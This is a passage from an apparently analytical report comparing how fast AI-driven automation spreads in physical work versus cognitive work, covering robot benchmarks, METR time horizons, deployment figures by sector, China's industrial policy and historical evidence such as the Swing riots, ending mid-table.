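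Some robot systems already join a slow planning model to a fast controller, as Binder proposes. His examples are Physical Intelligence's π0, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and Figure's Helix. A slow network can also send commands in batches. If the network takes 200 milliseconds to respond and the motors need a new command every 20 milliseconds, each batch must contain at least ten commands. The robot carries out one batch while the network prepares the next, so it may react slightly late if a glass slips.

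### Success rates, speed and unfamiliar places

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, reviews the evidence on 14 tasks and finds that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. Rivière and Denain consider speed a smaller problem than transfer, the ability to cope with objects and places that were not in the training data. The table gives some of the results they collected, mostly from the companies that built the robots.

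| Robot and task | Success rate | Speed | New places or objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | about 5 times slower than a person on simple items | folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home |
| Physical Intelligence, folding jeans | 75% | at least 10 times slower | no separate result |
| Figure, sorting packages for an hour | about 95% | about 4 times slower | not shown |
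| ByteDance, threading shoelaces | 83% | about 5 times slower | not shown |
| DYNA Robotics, folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | about 60% of human speed | folded laundry in a lobby and a car park |

The napkin test is especially informative because the robot worked a whole day without human help. It folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate, or about five failures. But napkins are flat and uniform, and a badly folded one does no harm.

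The evidence on Gemini Robotics is thinner. Rivière and Denain report that version 1.5 inserted and removed power, USB and network cables at the front of a computer, and kept working after physical disturbances that would have caused problems for a hand-coded controller. Another DeepMind robot took about four times as long as a person to lace shoes. Rivière and Denain give no success rates for these demonstrations. No robot had yet been tested on connecting all the cables inside a cramped computer case, where it would have a limited view and need to work around other parts.

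Physical Intelligence has some of the best evidence that robot skills transfer to new homes. It trained its π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes, and the model then tidied bedrooms in other homes. The model performed almost as well as a comparison model trained in the test homes, although it often failed on the first try. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor. The company claims that robots using the new model can do tasks they were never explicitly trained on, according to the news site OODA Loop.

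Companies that choose their own tasks, robots and rooms are hard to compare. *RoboColosseum* (2026) introduces a benchmark for such comparisons. It connects test sites in different places and initially covers four kinds of robot, five vision-language-action models and three leading language models. In one part, every model receives the same 100 demonstrations of each task, and testers judge the models by common criteria for success and progress.

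At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, robots set sprint records but struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026). OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) describes officials putting out a fire on a robot that had hit the barrier at the end of the 100-metre final. It also quotes robotics professor Jonathan Hurst, who said the true test would be hours of autonomous, economically valuable work in warehouses and factories.

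### Holson's household Olympics

Holson wanted a robot competition based on chores, so in September 2025 he posted 15 tasks and filmed himself doing them. The tasks were in five groups, each with a bronze, silver and gold level. A robot could win bronze for folding an inside-out T-shirt, silver for making a peanut butter sandwich and gold for using a key. It had to work autonomously, in an uncut video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

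He chose tasks that he thought would require new techniques. Spreading peanut butter seemed to need a sense of force, and turning a sock inside out seemed to need a hand with many fingers. He expected the hardest tasks to take a year to a year and a half, except for hanging up a dress shirt, which he thought might take three to ten years.

Within about three months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 tasks using cameras and simple two-fingered grippers, with no force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" this approach. He cut his estimate of when home robots will arrive from at least 15 years away to at least six. He then set harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*, starting with catching a thrown egg.

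*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the company's own account, reports weaker results than the medal count suggests. On average, the company's robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. They could not hang the shirt because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and they could peel an orange only with a tool, which was against the rules. The account does not give the number of attempts. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks.

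Viewers cannot tell from a video how many attempts came before it. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in three takes, and one that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance in 20 takes. Under Holson's ban on cuts, a team can still discard failed attempts, though it cannot join the good parts of several.

Showing that a robot is highly reliable takes a lot of testing. A robot with a true success rate of 99% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 attempts without a failure, so a team needs roughly 300 consecutive successes to be 95% confident that the rate is above 99%, and about 3,000 for 99.9%. At five minutes an attempt, that is 25 hours of testing for 99% and 250 hours for 99.9%. The team would also have to vary the room and the objects, because thousands of successes with one sock on one table are little evidence of how the robot would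 do with another sock.

### Time horizons for software and driving

METR measures an AI system's ability to do cognitive work by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time skilled humans need. METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

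*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) found the same doubling time over the full period after adding more tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

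These tasks still have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The professionals also knew little about each project beforehand, so an experienced employee would often be faster. A two-hour horizon does not mean AI can do any two hours of office work.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared AI systems' time horizons in software with those in other kinds of task. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. On tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen or web pages, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. In a sample of 550 failures on OSWorld, one of these screen-based tests, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, so the systems were often better at planning actions than at clicking accurately.

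Driving improved the slowest. METR used reports of how far Tesla cars travelled before the driver took over from the self-driving software, and counted an hour without a takeover as success at an hour-long task. The time horizon doubled about every 20 months. At that rate it grows eightfold in five years, whereas a horizon that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold.

This comparison is useful, but it covers only one company, Tesla. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, although Waymo does not publish the data needed to calculate a horizon. Tesla owners may also switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. Driving is not representative of physical work in general, either. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can safely be 10 centimetres off course while crossing a room, but not while grasping a glass.

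For robot arms, METR collected results on RLBench, a set of simulated tasks, and estimated human times from the length of the benchmark's demonstrations. METR had not yet tested how strongly the length of these tasks predicts failure, and a time horizon means little without that relationship. Length may not predict failure well, because turning a key takes a person only seconds but is harder for a robot than folding a towel. Folding towels all day also counts as a short task repeated many times rather than a long task.

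The tests are therefore stronger evidence of a large gap in present ability than of a gap in the speed of progress. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in about half of their attempts at chores that mostly take a person seconds or minutes, but they reached that level much sooner than Holson expected. The slow progress of Tesla's cars also does not show that robot hands will improve equally slowly.

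### Why a factory needs more than 80%

A success rate that sounds respectable in a laboratory can be useless on a production line. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a robot that packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse trial. Suppose that a similar robot works an eight-hour shift, attempts 1,320 items and needs a minute of a person's time after every failure:

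| Success rate | Failures per shift | Average time between failures | Human help per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 660 | 44 seconds | 11 hours |
| 80% | 264 | 1.8 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 95% | 66 | 7 minutes | 66 minutes |
| 99% | 13 | 36 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.3 | 6 hours | about 1 minute |

At 50%, one person could not keep up with a single robot. At 95%, one person could look after about seven, and at 99% about 36, as long as they did not all fail at once. Rivière and Denain report from interviews with roboticists that warehouse picking robots already in commercial service exceed 99%, and may reach 99.9%. In the other trial RoboHorizon describes, a laundry robot ran autonomously 92% of the time, which leaves 38 minutes in every eight hours when it did not.

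Failures also accumulate when a job has several steps. If a product passes through ten stations and each succeeds 99% of the time, only about 90% of the products come out right.

Time horizons also shrink as the required success rate rises. METR found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. On its software tasks, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of about three hours and, if the same relationship held at much higher success rates, a 99% horizon of about five minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

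If a self-driving car needs a human takeover at random, once an hour on average, it has a 50% chance of driving for 42 minutes without one. For a 99% chance, the drive can last only 36 seconds.

Software can tolerate a low success rate more easily than physical work. A programmer can test an AI system's code, discard it and ask for another version with little effort, but a robot that breaks a jar can't undo the damage by trying again. Repeated attempts don't always help with software, though. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

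### Does dexterity depend on touch?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that robots will not become skilled with their hands just by watching people. The skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. In a Swedish experiment, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

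Brooks also thinks robot companies have misunderstood earlier successes in machine learning. Engineers process sound before speech recognition systems learn from it, though the systems seem to learn from sound directly. The processing methods came from telephone research into what a listener needs to hear. Image and language systems rely on similar preparation. But nobody has developed a way to record, store and replay what a hand feels. A video shows how the fingers moved but not the forces involved.

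In September 2025 Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Six months earlier Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had called it "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American.

Brooks had cited Holson's tasks as examples of the general dexterity that robots lacked. By the end of the year, robots had done most of them without a sense of touch. Wrist cameras showed the gripper's rubber pads bending and the bread sinking under the knife, and the network could estimate the force from these images. This is strong evidence that such tasks do not need touch sensors, but weaker evidence against Brooks's broader position, because he was asking for skill that carries over to new tasks, and the robots needed new training data for each of Holson's tasks.

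The match experiment supports either side. The woman lit the match, and although she was four times slower, that is close to the speed of today's robots. But she had a lifetime of practice with full feeling in her fingers, so the experiment does not show that someone could learn the skill without touch.

Binder's example of people who farm and weld with hook prostheses partly answers this, because wearers must learn new movements with two rigid fingers. But they feel some of the force through the cable that works the hook, and most have long experience handling objects. Binder also argues that factories can avoid much of the difficulty by changing the work. Engineers can add pins that guide parts into place, use connectors designed for machines, and run cables where a robot can reach them.

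Redesign is much easier in a new factory than in an old building full of pipes. If touch remains a problem, it will probably delay repair and installation far more than routine production.

### Will more data be enough?

Robot data is scarce partly because, as Physical Intelligence points out, nobody posts detailed instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a pan. Companies can record their own data by operating robots remotely, but a robot that only imitates its operator cannot do better than the operator does with clumsy controls.

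There is good evidence that broad robot experience makes each new task easier to learn. Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of new data for most of Holson's tasks. An ordinary vision-language model that it trained on the tasks without the earlier robot experience never succeeded, and got only 9% of the way through a task on average. The Toyota Research Institute ran a larger comparison, with 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. A model with broad initial training matched or beat models trained for a single task in nearly every case.

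Cheaper sources of data may help too. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its models began to benefit from videos of people as it scaled the models up. If that continues, companies will need fewer hours of remote robot operation, though the videos will still lack the touch information that Brooks considers essential.

These results show that more varied data helps, but they can't be used to predict how much more reliable a robot would become with another thousand hours of it. Holson's impression is that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data. Suppose a robot needs nine hours of demonstrations to handle one sock on one table. By his rule it would need 90 hours to cope with different tables, 900 for different rooms as well, and 9,000 to handle other clothes too. A hundred operators could record 9,000 hours in less than twelve eight-hour days, so a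 well-funded company could easily afford it for one valuable chore. Doing the same for thousands of different jobs would be practical only if most of what a robot learned from one job carried over to the next.

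## Where automation has spread so far, sector by sector

The order in which industries adopt automation can be seen only in records of machines at work, because laboratory tests measure what machines can do rather than where they are used. By late 2026, robots and driverless vehicles were working in every major physical industry, but in each they did a narrow range of jobs, most often transport.

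Many automated machines are poor evidence about AI. A car-factory arm that repeats a stored path all day is a kind of automation that dates from 1961, when General Motors put the first industrial robot to work handling hot metal castings. The spread of such arms depends mainly on wages and robot prices. The physical-first account is a forecast about AI, so testing it requires looking at machines that run on models trained on data, such as a driverless taxi or an arm that recognises unfamiliar parcels. Most published counts include both kinds of machine without separating them.

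### Factories

Factories around the world had about 5 million working robots at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (International Federation of Robotics, September 2026). Companies installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. The federation, the robot industry's trade body, forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which implies growth of 7% to 8% a year, slower than in 2025.

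China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%. Installations also rose by 12% in the United States, to 38,500, but fell by 19% in Japan, 11% in Italy and 8% in Germany. If AI had already made robots much more useful to factories in general, sales would probably not have fallen in three such large markets. However, a weak car industry could have hidden some of the effect in Germany.

Even the most automated countries have far more factory workers than robots. South Korea leads with 1,066 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, or about one for every nine, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026). The United States has 323 and China 193. The world average is 152, or about one for every 66.

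China's robot density is much lower than the figure in many older articles because new Chinese labour statistics count many more workers. Gadget's *China moves up global robot ranking* reported a density of 470 for 2023, ahead of Germany and Japan, based on a manufacturing workforce of about 37 million. Using the new statistics, the International Federation of Robotics put the density for 2024 at 166, although China installed nearly 300,000 more robots that year.

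About 59% of new robots move materials or load and unload other machines, and 16% weld or solder, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. People still do much of the assembly, inspection and repair, and they reprogram the line when the product changes. The International Federation of Robotics says advances in AI, machine vision and sensing are making robots more capable, but its headline totals do not separate robots that use learned control from those that don't.

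### Warehouses

Amazon operates more robots than any other organisation, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reports that the company deployed its millionth robot in June 2025 and had about 1.58 million employees at the end of that year, including those outside its warehouses.

Most of Amazon's million robots are low platforms that carry whole shelving units to a worker. The worker then takes out an item, scans it and puts it where it needs to go, according to Spider's Web's *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026). The platforms descend from the Kiva robots, which navigated by stickers on the floor, so the total mostly reflects a transport system that predates recent AI. Amazon now uses AI models to direct the robots' traffic, and claims that the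 models have cut their travel time by 10%.

Amazon's robotic arms depend more on learned models. One, Robin, lifts parcels out of jumbled piles with suction cups, and another, Sparrow, recognises hundreds of millions of different products. Amazon expects its fleet of arms to more than double in 2026. But Vulcan, an arm with a sense of touch that can reach into crowded shelves, works at only two sites, in Spokane and Hamburg. Amazon does not plan to use it more widely until 2027. People still do most of the picking and stowing.

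Two common statistics exaggerate how much Amazon's warehouse robots do. Amazon says they play a role in 75% of customer orders, but an order can count even if a robot only carried the shelf. *Amazon Now Employs Nearly as Many Robots as People in Its Warehouses* (Shibu, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal analysis in which packages shipped per employee rose from 175 in 2015 to about 3,870 in 2024. Robots cannot explain most of that 22-fold rise. Over the same years, Amazon built its own delivery network and began to ship parcels it had previously handed to other carriers.

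An Amazon executive told Fortune (2025) that a warehouse with 1,000 workers might still need at least that many after adding more robots, because more orders would produce more errors and unusual cases for people to handle. Amazon has an interest in saying so, but this is what we would expect from robots that handle 99% of items correctly.

Suppliers sold 117,500 professional robots for transport and logistics in 2025, 21% more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). This market is growing about twice as fast as the market for factory robots.

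### Robotaxis and driverless lorries

Robotaxis are the clearest case of learned models doing paid physical work without a person on board. Alphabet's Waymo was open to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city, but Bloomberg's estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars, about a third of them around San Francisco (reproduced in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

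Better data exist for California, where companies must report to the state regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) finds that Waymo completed about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. But it completed 3% fewer rides from July to September than in the previous three months, partly because it had stopped using motorways for more than two months.

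Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California that quarter, 48% of them without a passenger. All vehicles in the state cover very roughly 80 billion miles a quarter, so Waymo accounted for about 0.04% of the traffic. If its mileage doubled every year, its share would reach 1% in four to five years.

The cars also still need people. Waymo's remote staff helped them 161,824 times in the quarter, or about four times for every 100 rides. That was about once every 200 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. If that rate holds, Waymo will need more remote staff as its fleet grows, as well as more people to clean, charge and repair the cars.

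Chinese companies operate on a similar scale. Baidu said that its Apollo Go service peaked at more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, a figure that is now a year old.

Driverless lorries are well behind. Aurora, the best-known American developer, began driverless deliveries in Texas in April 2025. Land Line's *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025) reports that six months later the company had five lorries in regular service, still with observers in the cab at a partner's request, and hoped to deploy hundreds in 2026. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, puts Aurora's total at 440,000 miles by June 2026. A long-haul driver covers perhaps 100,000 miles a year, so that is about a year's work for four or five drivers.

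The haulier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 Aurora-powered lorries, and production is due to reach 1,000 vehicles in 2027. But in late October 2026 Aurora was still dealing with late parts and quality checks that had slowed assembly, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026). The company lost $234 million in the third quarter on revenue of $3 million, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026).

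### Mines, farms and building sites

Mines suit driverless vehicles because they have private roads, repetitive routes and few pedestrians. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 autonomous haul trucks (giant trucks that carry ore and waste rock) in July 2026. That is 48% more than the total of 3,832 a year earlier, reported in GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector 2025* (2025). Both totals include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have a driver.

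Autonomous machines make up only about 4.2% of the world's mining trucks, surface drills and underground loaders, according to an estimate in Mining Technology. In Australia, well over 10% of haul trucks are autonomous or ready to be. People still drive most of the rest, and they also do the blasting, the maintenance and much of the loading.

Mining fits the physical-first account better than any other sector, but its automation began without modern AI. In 2008, Komatsu deployed its first commercial driverless haul trucks, which a central computer directed along satellite-guided routes. The company commissioned its 1,000th truck in the largest size class in 2026, according to Skillings. Newer systems rely more on learned vision. Pronto, a Californian company with a camera-based system, has agreed to automate more than 100 trucks for the building-materials company Heidelberg Materials over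 three years, according to Mining Technology.

The most common automation in farming also involves little AI. By 2023, about 70% of large American crop farms used tractors that steer themselves by satellite, according to the US Department of Agriculture, but a person usually still sits in the cab. The equipment maker John Deere sells a sprayer that uses cameras and a trained model to pick out weeds, and says farmers used it on more than 5 million acres in 2025. For comparison, Americans plant about 180 million acres of maize and soya a year. Most soft fruit still needs human pickers.

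Construction has changed the least. The robots on sale print floor plans onto concrete, drill holes in ceilings or tie reinforcing bars on bridge decks. A crew has to move each machine into place and do the rest of the job. Several start-ups are equipping excavators to dig without an operator, but they have far fewer machines than the mining industry, which has thousands of autonomous vehicles. This matters for an industrial explosion because construction makes up almost a fifth of the fastest-growing economy in Binder's model.

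### Humanoid robots

Suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoid robots for professional use in 2025, or roughly one for every 86 new industrial robots. Many did no productive work. Research institutions bought some, and companies used others to generate training data, according to a robotics federation official in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Carmakers were among the main early customers, but they were testing only a handful or at most a few dozen in their plants. The federation says most current uses are specialised and often need a remote operator.

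Nobody has published a reliable count of humanoid robots doing paid work without an operator. Based on this description, the number was probably in the hundreds at most in 2025.

Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. The 2026 forecast requires sales to rise about thirteenfold in one year. Even if that happens, shipments will be a poor measure of automation as long as so many buyers want the robots for research or data collection.

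### Cognitive work over the same period

AI has spread much faster in office work than in physical industries, especially in programming. Google's chief executive said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

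Both companies sell AI and measured these shares themselves. The shares also count only code, and engineers still decide what to build and check the results. Even so, no physical industry has seen a comparable change in little more than a year.

OpenAI's annualised revenue also rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, and The Business Times reported in August 2026 that it had passed $40 billion. Some of that money comes from people using chatbots at home, but customers still pay far more for AI that works with text and code than for AI that drives lorries.

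Adoption is much slower among businesses in general. In answers to the same US Census Bureau survey question, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis noted in August 2026. A firm can count as a user whether AI does most of its accounts or only drafts the occasional email, so the share measures how many firms use AI, not how much work they have automated.

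### Why machines spread slowly

Physical machines take a long time to spread even when they work, partly because companies wait for old equipment to wear out. If lorries last 15 years and every new one sold from tomorrow drove itself, half the lorries on the road would still need drivers seven and a half years later.

The electrification of American factories is the classic example. As the economic historian Paul David recounts in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Thomas Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in factories in 1900 and did not reach half until about 1920.

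Early adopters of electric power replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The greater gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around a shaft, and they could use lighter, single-storey buildings. But this often required a new factory, and few owners wanted to abandon one that still worked.

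Robots may follow the same pattern. A humanoid that takes a worker's place on an existing line is like the large motor in the old engine room, while a factory designed for robots from the start is like the new single-storey building. If so, countries building many new factories should automate faster than those with old ones.

Adapting a machine to each site adds further delay. Aurora first approved its software for daytime driving between Dallas and Houston, then for driving at night, and then for the route to El Paso. With its next release, in February 2026, Aurora tripled its network to ten routes. The company says it can now largely automate the mapping of a new road after one manual drive. If that works as well as claimed, later routes should come much faster than the first few.

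Safety approval also takes time. In August 2026, California's regulator approved a large expansion of Waymo's service to cover 18 counties, but Waymo said it would enter the new areas gradually. The robotics federation lists safety standards among the main obstacles to humanoids, along with the cost of training and maintenance.

However, adoption is sometimes slow because of technical limits rather than regulators or old buildings. For example, bad weather restricted Aurora's driverless lorries in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025.

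Software avoids many of these delays, because a company can give its employees a new AI model without building or scrapping anything. Companies may still need years to reorganise their work around AI, as factories did with electric motors, but they can begin much sooner. Adoption would therefore probably be faster in cognitive work than in physical work, even if machines had become equally good at both at the same time.

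### China's bet on industry

The Chinese government is trying to speed up automation in physical industries. Its "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% adoption in six priority areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The areas include science, consumer services and government as well as industry, so the plan does not put factories ahead of offices. Its targets are also loose, because a company could claim to have adopted AI while barely using it.

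Other Chinese policies focus on machines. The industry ministry's 2023 guidelines called for mass production of humanoid robots by 2025. In March 2025 the government's annual work report named embodied AI, which controls robots and other physical machines, as an industry of the future. These policies fit the view, which Hannas and colleagues found in China, that AI may need experience of the physical world to become general. They also suit China's huge manufacturing sector and shrinking working-age population.

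Almost all of the recent growth in two sectors has been in China. The table combines the totals above with The Straits Times' figure of 542,000 robots installed in 2024 and the exact 2025 total of 603,000 from DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*.

| Measure | Earlier year | Later year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robots installed in China, 2024 and 2025 | 295,000 | 354,000 | 20% |
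| Factory robots installed elsewhere | 247,000 | 249,000 | 1% |
| Autonomous haul trucks in China, July 2025 and July 2026 | 2,090 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Autonomous haul trucks elsewhere | 1,742 | 1,841 | 6% |

Outside China, the number of new factory robots barely changed and driverless mining grew slowly. The acceleration in the world totals for mining automation came mainly from China.

Policy is only part of the explanation. China installed over half of the world's new factory robots in 2024, before "AI Plus" existed. It also has many new plants and mines, where companies can choose automated equipment without scrapping old machines. State support can distort the figures. In November 2025, China's planning agency warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots, with more than 150 companies making them. Some of these companies' sales may be due more to subsidies than to the robots' usefulness.

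China could still be a partial exception to the order in other countries. If its mines and factories keep automating at this pace while its offices adopt AI slowly, it could roughly follow a physical-first sequence. The mining figures are the best evidence of this so far. The factory figures are weaker evidence because most of the machines are probably conventional robot arms.

### One after another or all together?

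Robots and driverless vehicles are spreading through factories, warehouses, roads and mines at the same time but at very different speeds, and none of these sectors is close to running without people.

| Activity | Growth over the latest year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Factory robots in use worldwide | 9% | 8 years |
| Sales of transport and logistics robots | 21% | 3.6 years |
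| Autonomous haul trucks | 48% | 1.8 years |
| Waymo rides in California | 50% | 1.7 years |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2024 to 2025 | over 230% | 7 months |

These growth rates are not strictly comparable, since small totals are easier to double than large ones and revenue does not measure work done. The number of factory robots, for example, is growing slowly partly because there are already 5 million.

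The type of task predicts the order in which work is automated better than the industry does. In warehouses, mines and cities, machines have taken over carrying and driving before being able to handle varied objects. A warehouse can have automated its transport years ago and still rely on people to pick goods. This pattern resembles Drexler's picture of separate services more than automation spreading from one industry to the next.

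Among systems that run on learned models, adoption so far has come first in programming and other computer work, then in driving, and much later in skilled handling of objects. This order is close to the cognitive-first account, although most firms have automated only a small part of their office work. Factories had robots decades before offices had language models, but those robots were programmed machines, so their earlier adoption doesn't show where AI will spread next.

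## Social upheaval after automation: history and labour-market studies

The physical-first account predicts upheaval before AGI exists. Four signs can be used to test this prediction: lasting unemployment, unrest such as riots and strikes, large shifts in voting, and emergency laws to deal with displaced workers. These signs do not always occur together. A modest loss of work can set off riots, and voters can turn against governments while most people still have jobs.

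### The Swing riots

English farm labourers in the early nineteenth century earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain with a hand-held flail to loosen it from the husks. Andrew Meikle invented the first threshing machine in 1786. Each worker could thresh about five times as much grain with a horse-powered machine as by hand, and about ten times as much with a water-powered one. Farmers bought few machines until after 1810, when the machines became cheaper and more reliable.

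The "Captain Swing" riots broke out in Kent in August 1830 and spread across 45 counties. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army eventually put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

Historians have also blamed bad weather, a poor harvest, the loss of common land and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, counted riots and threshing machines in 9,674 parishes to separate the effect of the machines from these other causes. They found the machines mainly by searching 60 regional newspapers for advertisements, such as notices of farms for sale with a thresher. Riots occurred in 13.6% of parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% of those with one.

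That comparison could mislead, because farmers who feared a riot might have avoided buying a machine. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and wheat was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay, so farmers on clay had less reason to buy a machine regardless of how angry their labourers were. Parishes with only heavy soil had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than parishes with none. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives 6.4 riots per machine.

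This figure is probably far too high for a single machine, because the newspapers missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertised one. If the records missed machines at that rate everywhere, each recorded machine would represent about nine real ones, and the effect would be about 0.7 riots per machine. That is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

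The method works only if soil affected riots only through machines. In its favour, parishes with light soil had not been more prone to riots before 1830, and they had similar population densities and shares of farm workers. But the poor harvest of 1830 may have hit wheat-growing parishes especially hard, which would exaggerate the effect of the machines.

Unemployment was a poor guide to the unrest. Caprettini and Voth give winter unemployment as 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. Their summary table gives an average of 12.8%, so the lower figures probably measure the rise from summer to winter. Riots were twice as likely where the machines had spread, although the difference in unemployment was only about two percentage points. Many labourers presumably kept their jobs but feared losing them, or earned less.

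The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, perhaps because labourers could leave for work there. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more common land, which left labourers with no other source of income. Both comparisons are only suggestive, because Caprettini and Voth could not use the soil method on these smaller groups.

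The Swing riots are good evidence that automating one physical task can cause serious unrest without anything resembling AGI. However, they came 44 years after the threshing machine was invented and about 20 years after farmers began to adopt it more quickly.

### Which side governments take

Carl Benedikt Frey, who co-wrote the study of 702 occupations, argues in his book *The Technology Trap* (2019) that rulers before the Industrial Revolution often blocked new machines. Craft guilds had political influence and opposed anything that threatened their members' jobs, and monarchs feared unrest. In an interview with Aviva Investors, Frey said that Britain grew rich partly because its government was the first to side with manufacturers instead of rioters.

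Frey does not think the workers who resisted were irrational. The Luddites, who broke textile machines in the 1810s, were middle-income craftsmen, and factories replaced them with children. Cheaper cloth did not come close to making up for their lost income. Opposition weakened in the twentieth century because wages had risen and mass production needed many workers. He thinks this period ended around 1979, when American manufacturing employment peaked, and that automation has since removed many middle-income jobs.

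Unrest can result from automation, but it can also change which sectors automate first. If lorry drivers or dockworkers persuaded a government to ban driverless machines, physical automation would stall while AI continued to spread through offices. An earlier working paper on the Swing riots, also titled *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas where riots had occurred. Caprettini and Voth left this finding out of the abstract and conclusions of the published article, so it deserves less weight than their main result.

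### What industrial robots did to jobs

Industrial robots offer a more recent test. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied their effect on American local labour markets in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), and Wolfgang Dauth and his co-authors adapted the method to German counties. Neither team knew how many robots each place had, so they estimated it from the local mix of industries:

Predicted exposure = Σ (industry's share of local jobs) × (new robots per worker in that industry nationally)

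In Germany, carmakers added more than 100 robots per 1,000 workers between 1994 and 2014. A county where a fifth of workers made cars would therefore have a predicted exposure of at least 20 robots per 1,000 workers. A county with mostly hotels and farms would have almost none. Economists can compare how employment changed in the two kinds of county.

| Study | What it compares | Total employment | Pay and productivity |
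|---|---|---|---|
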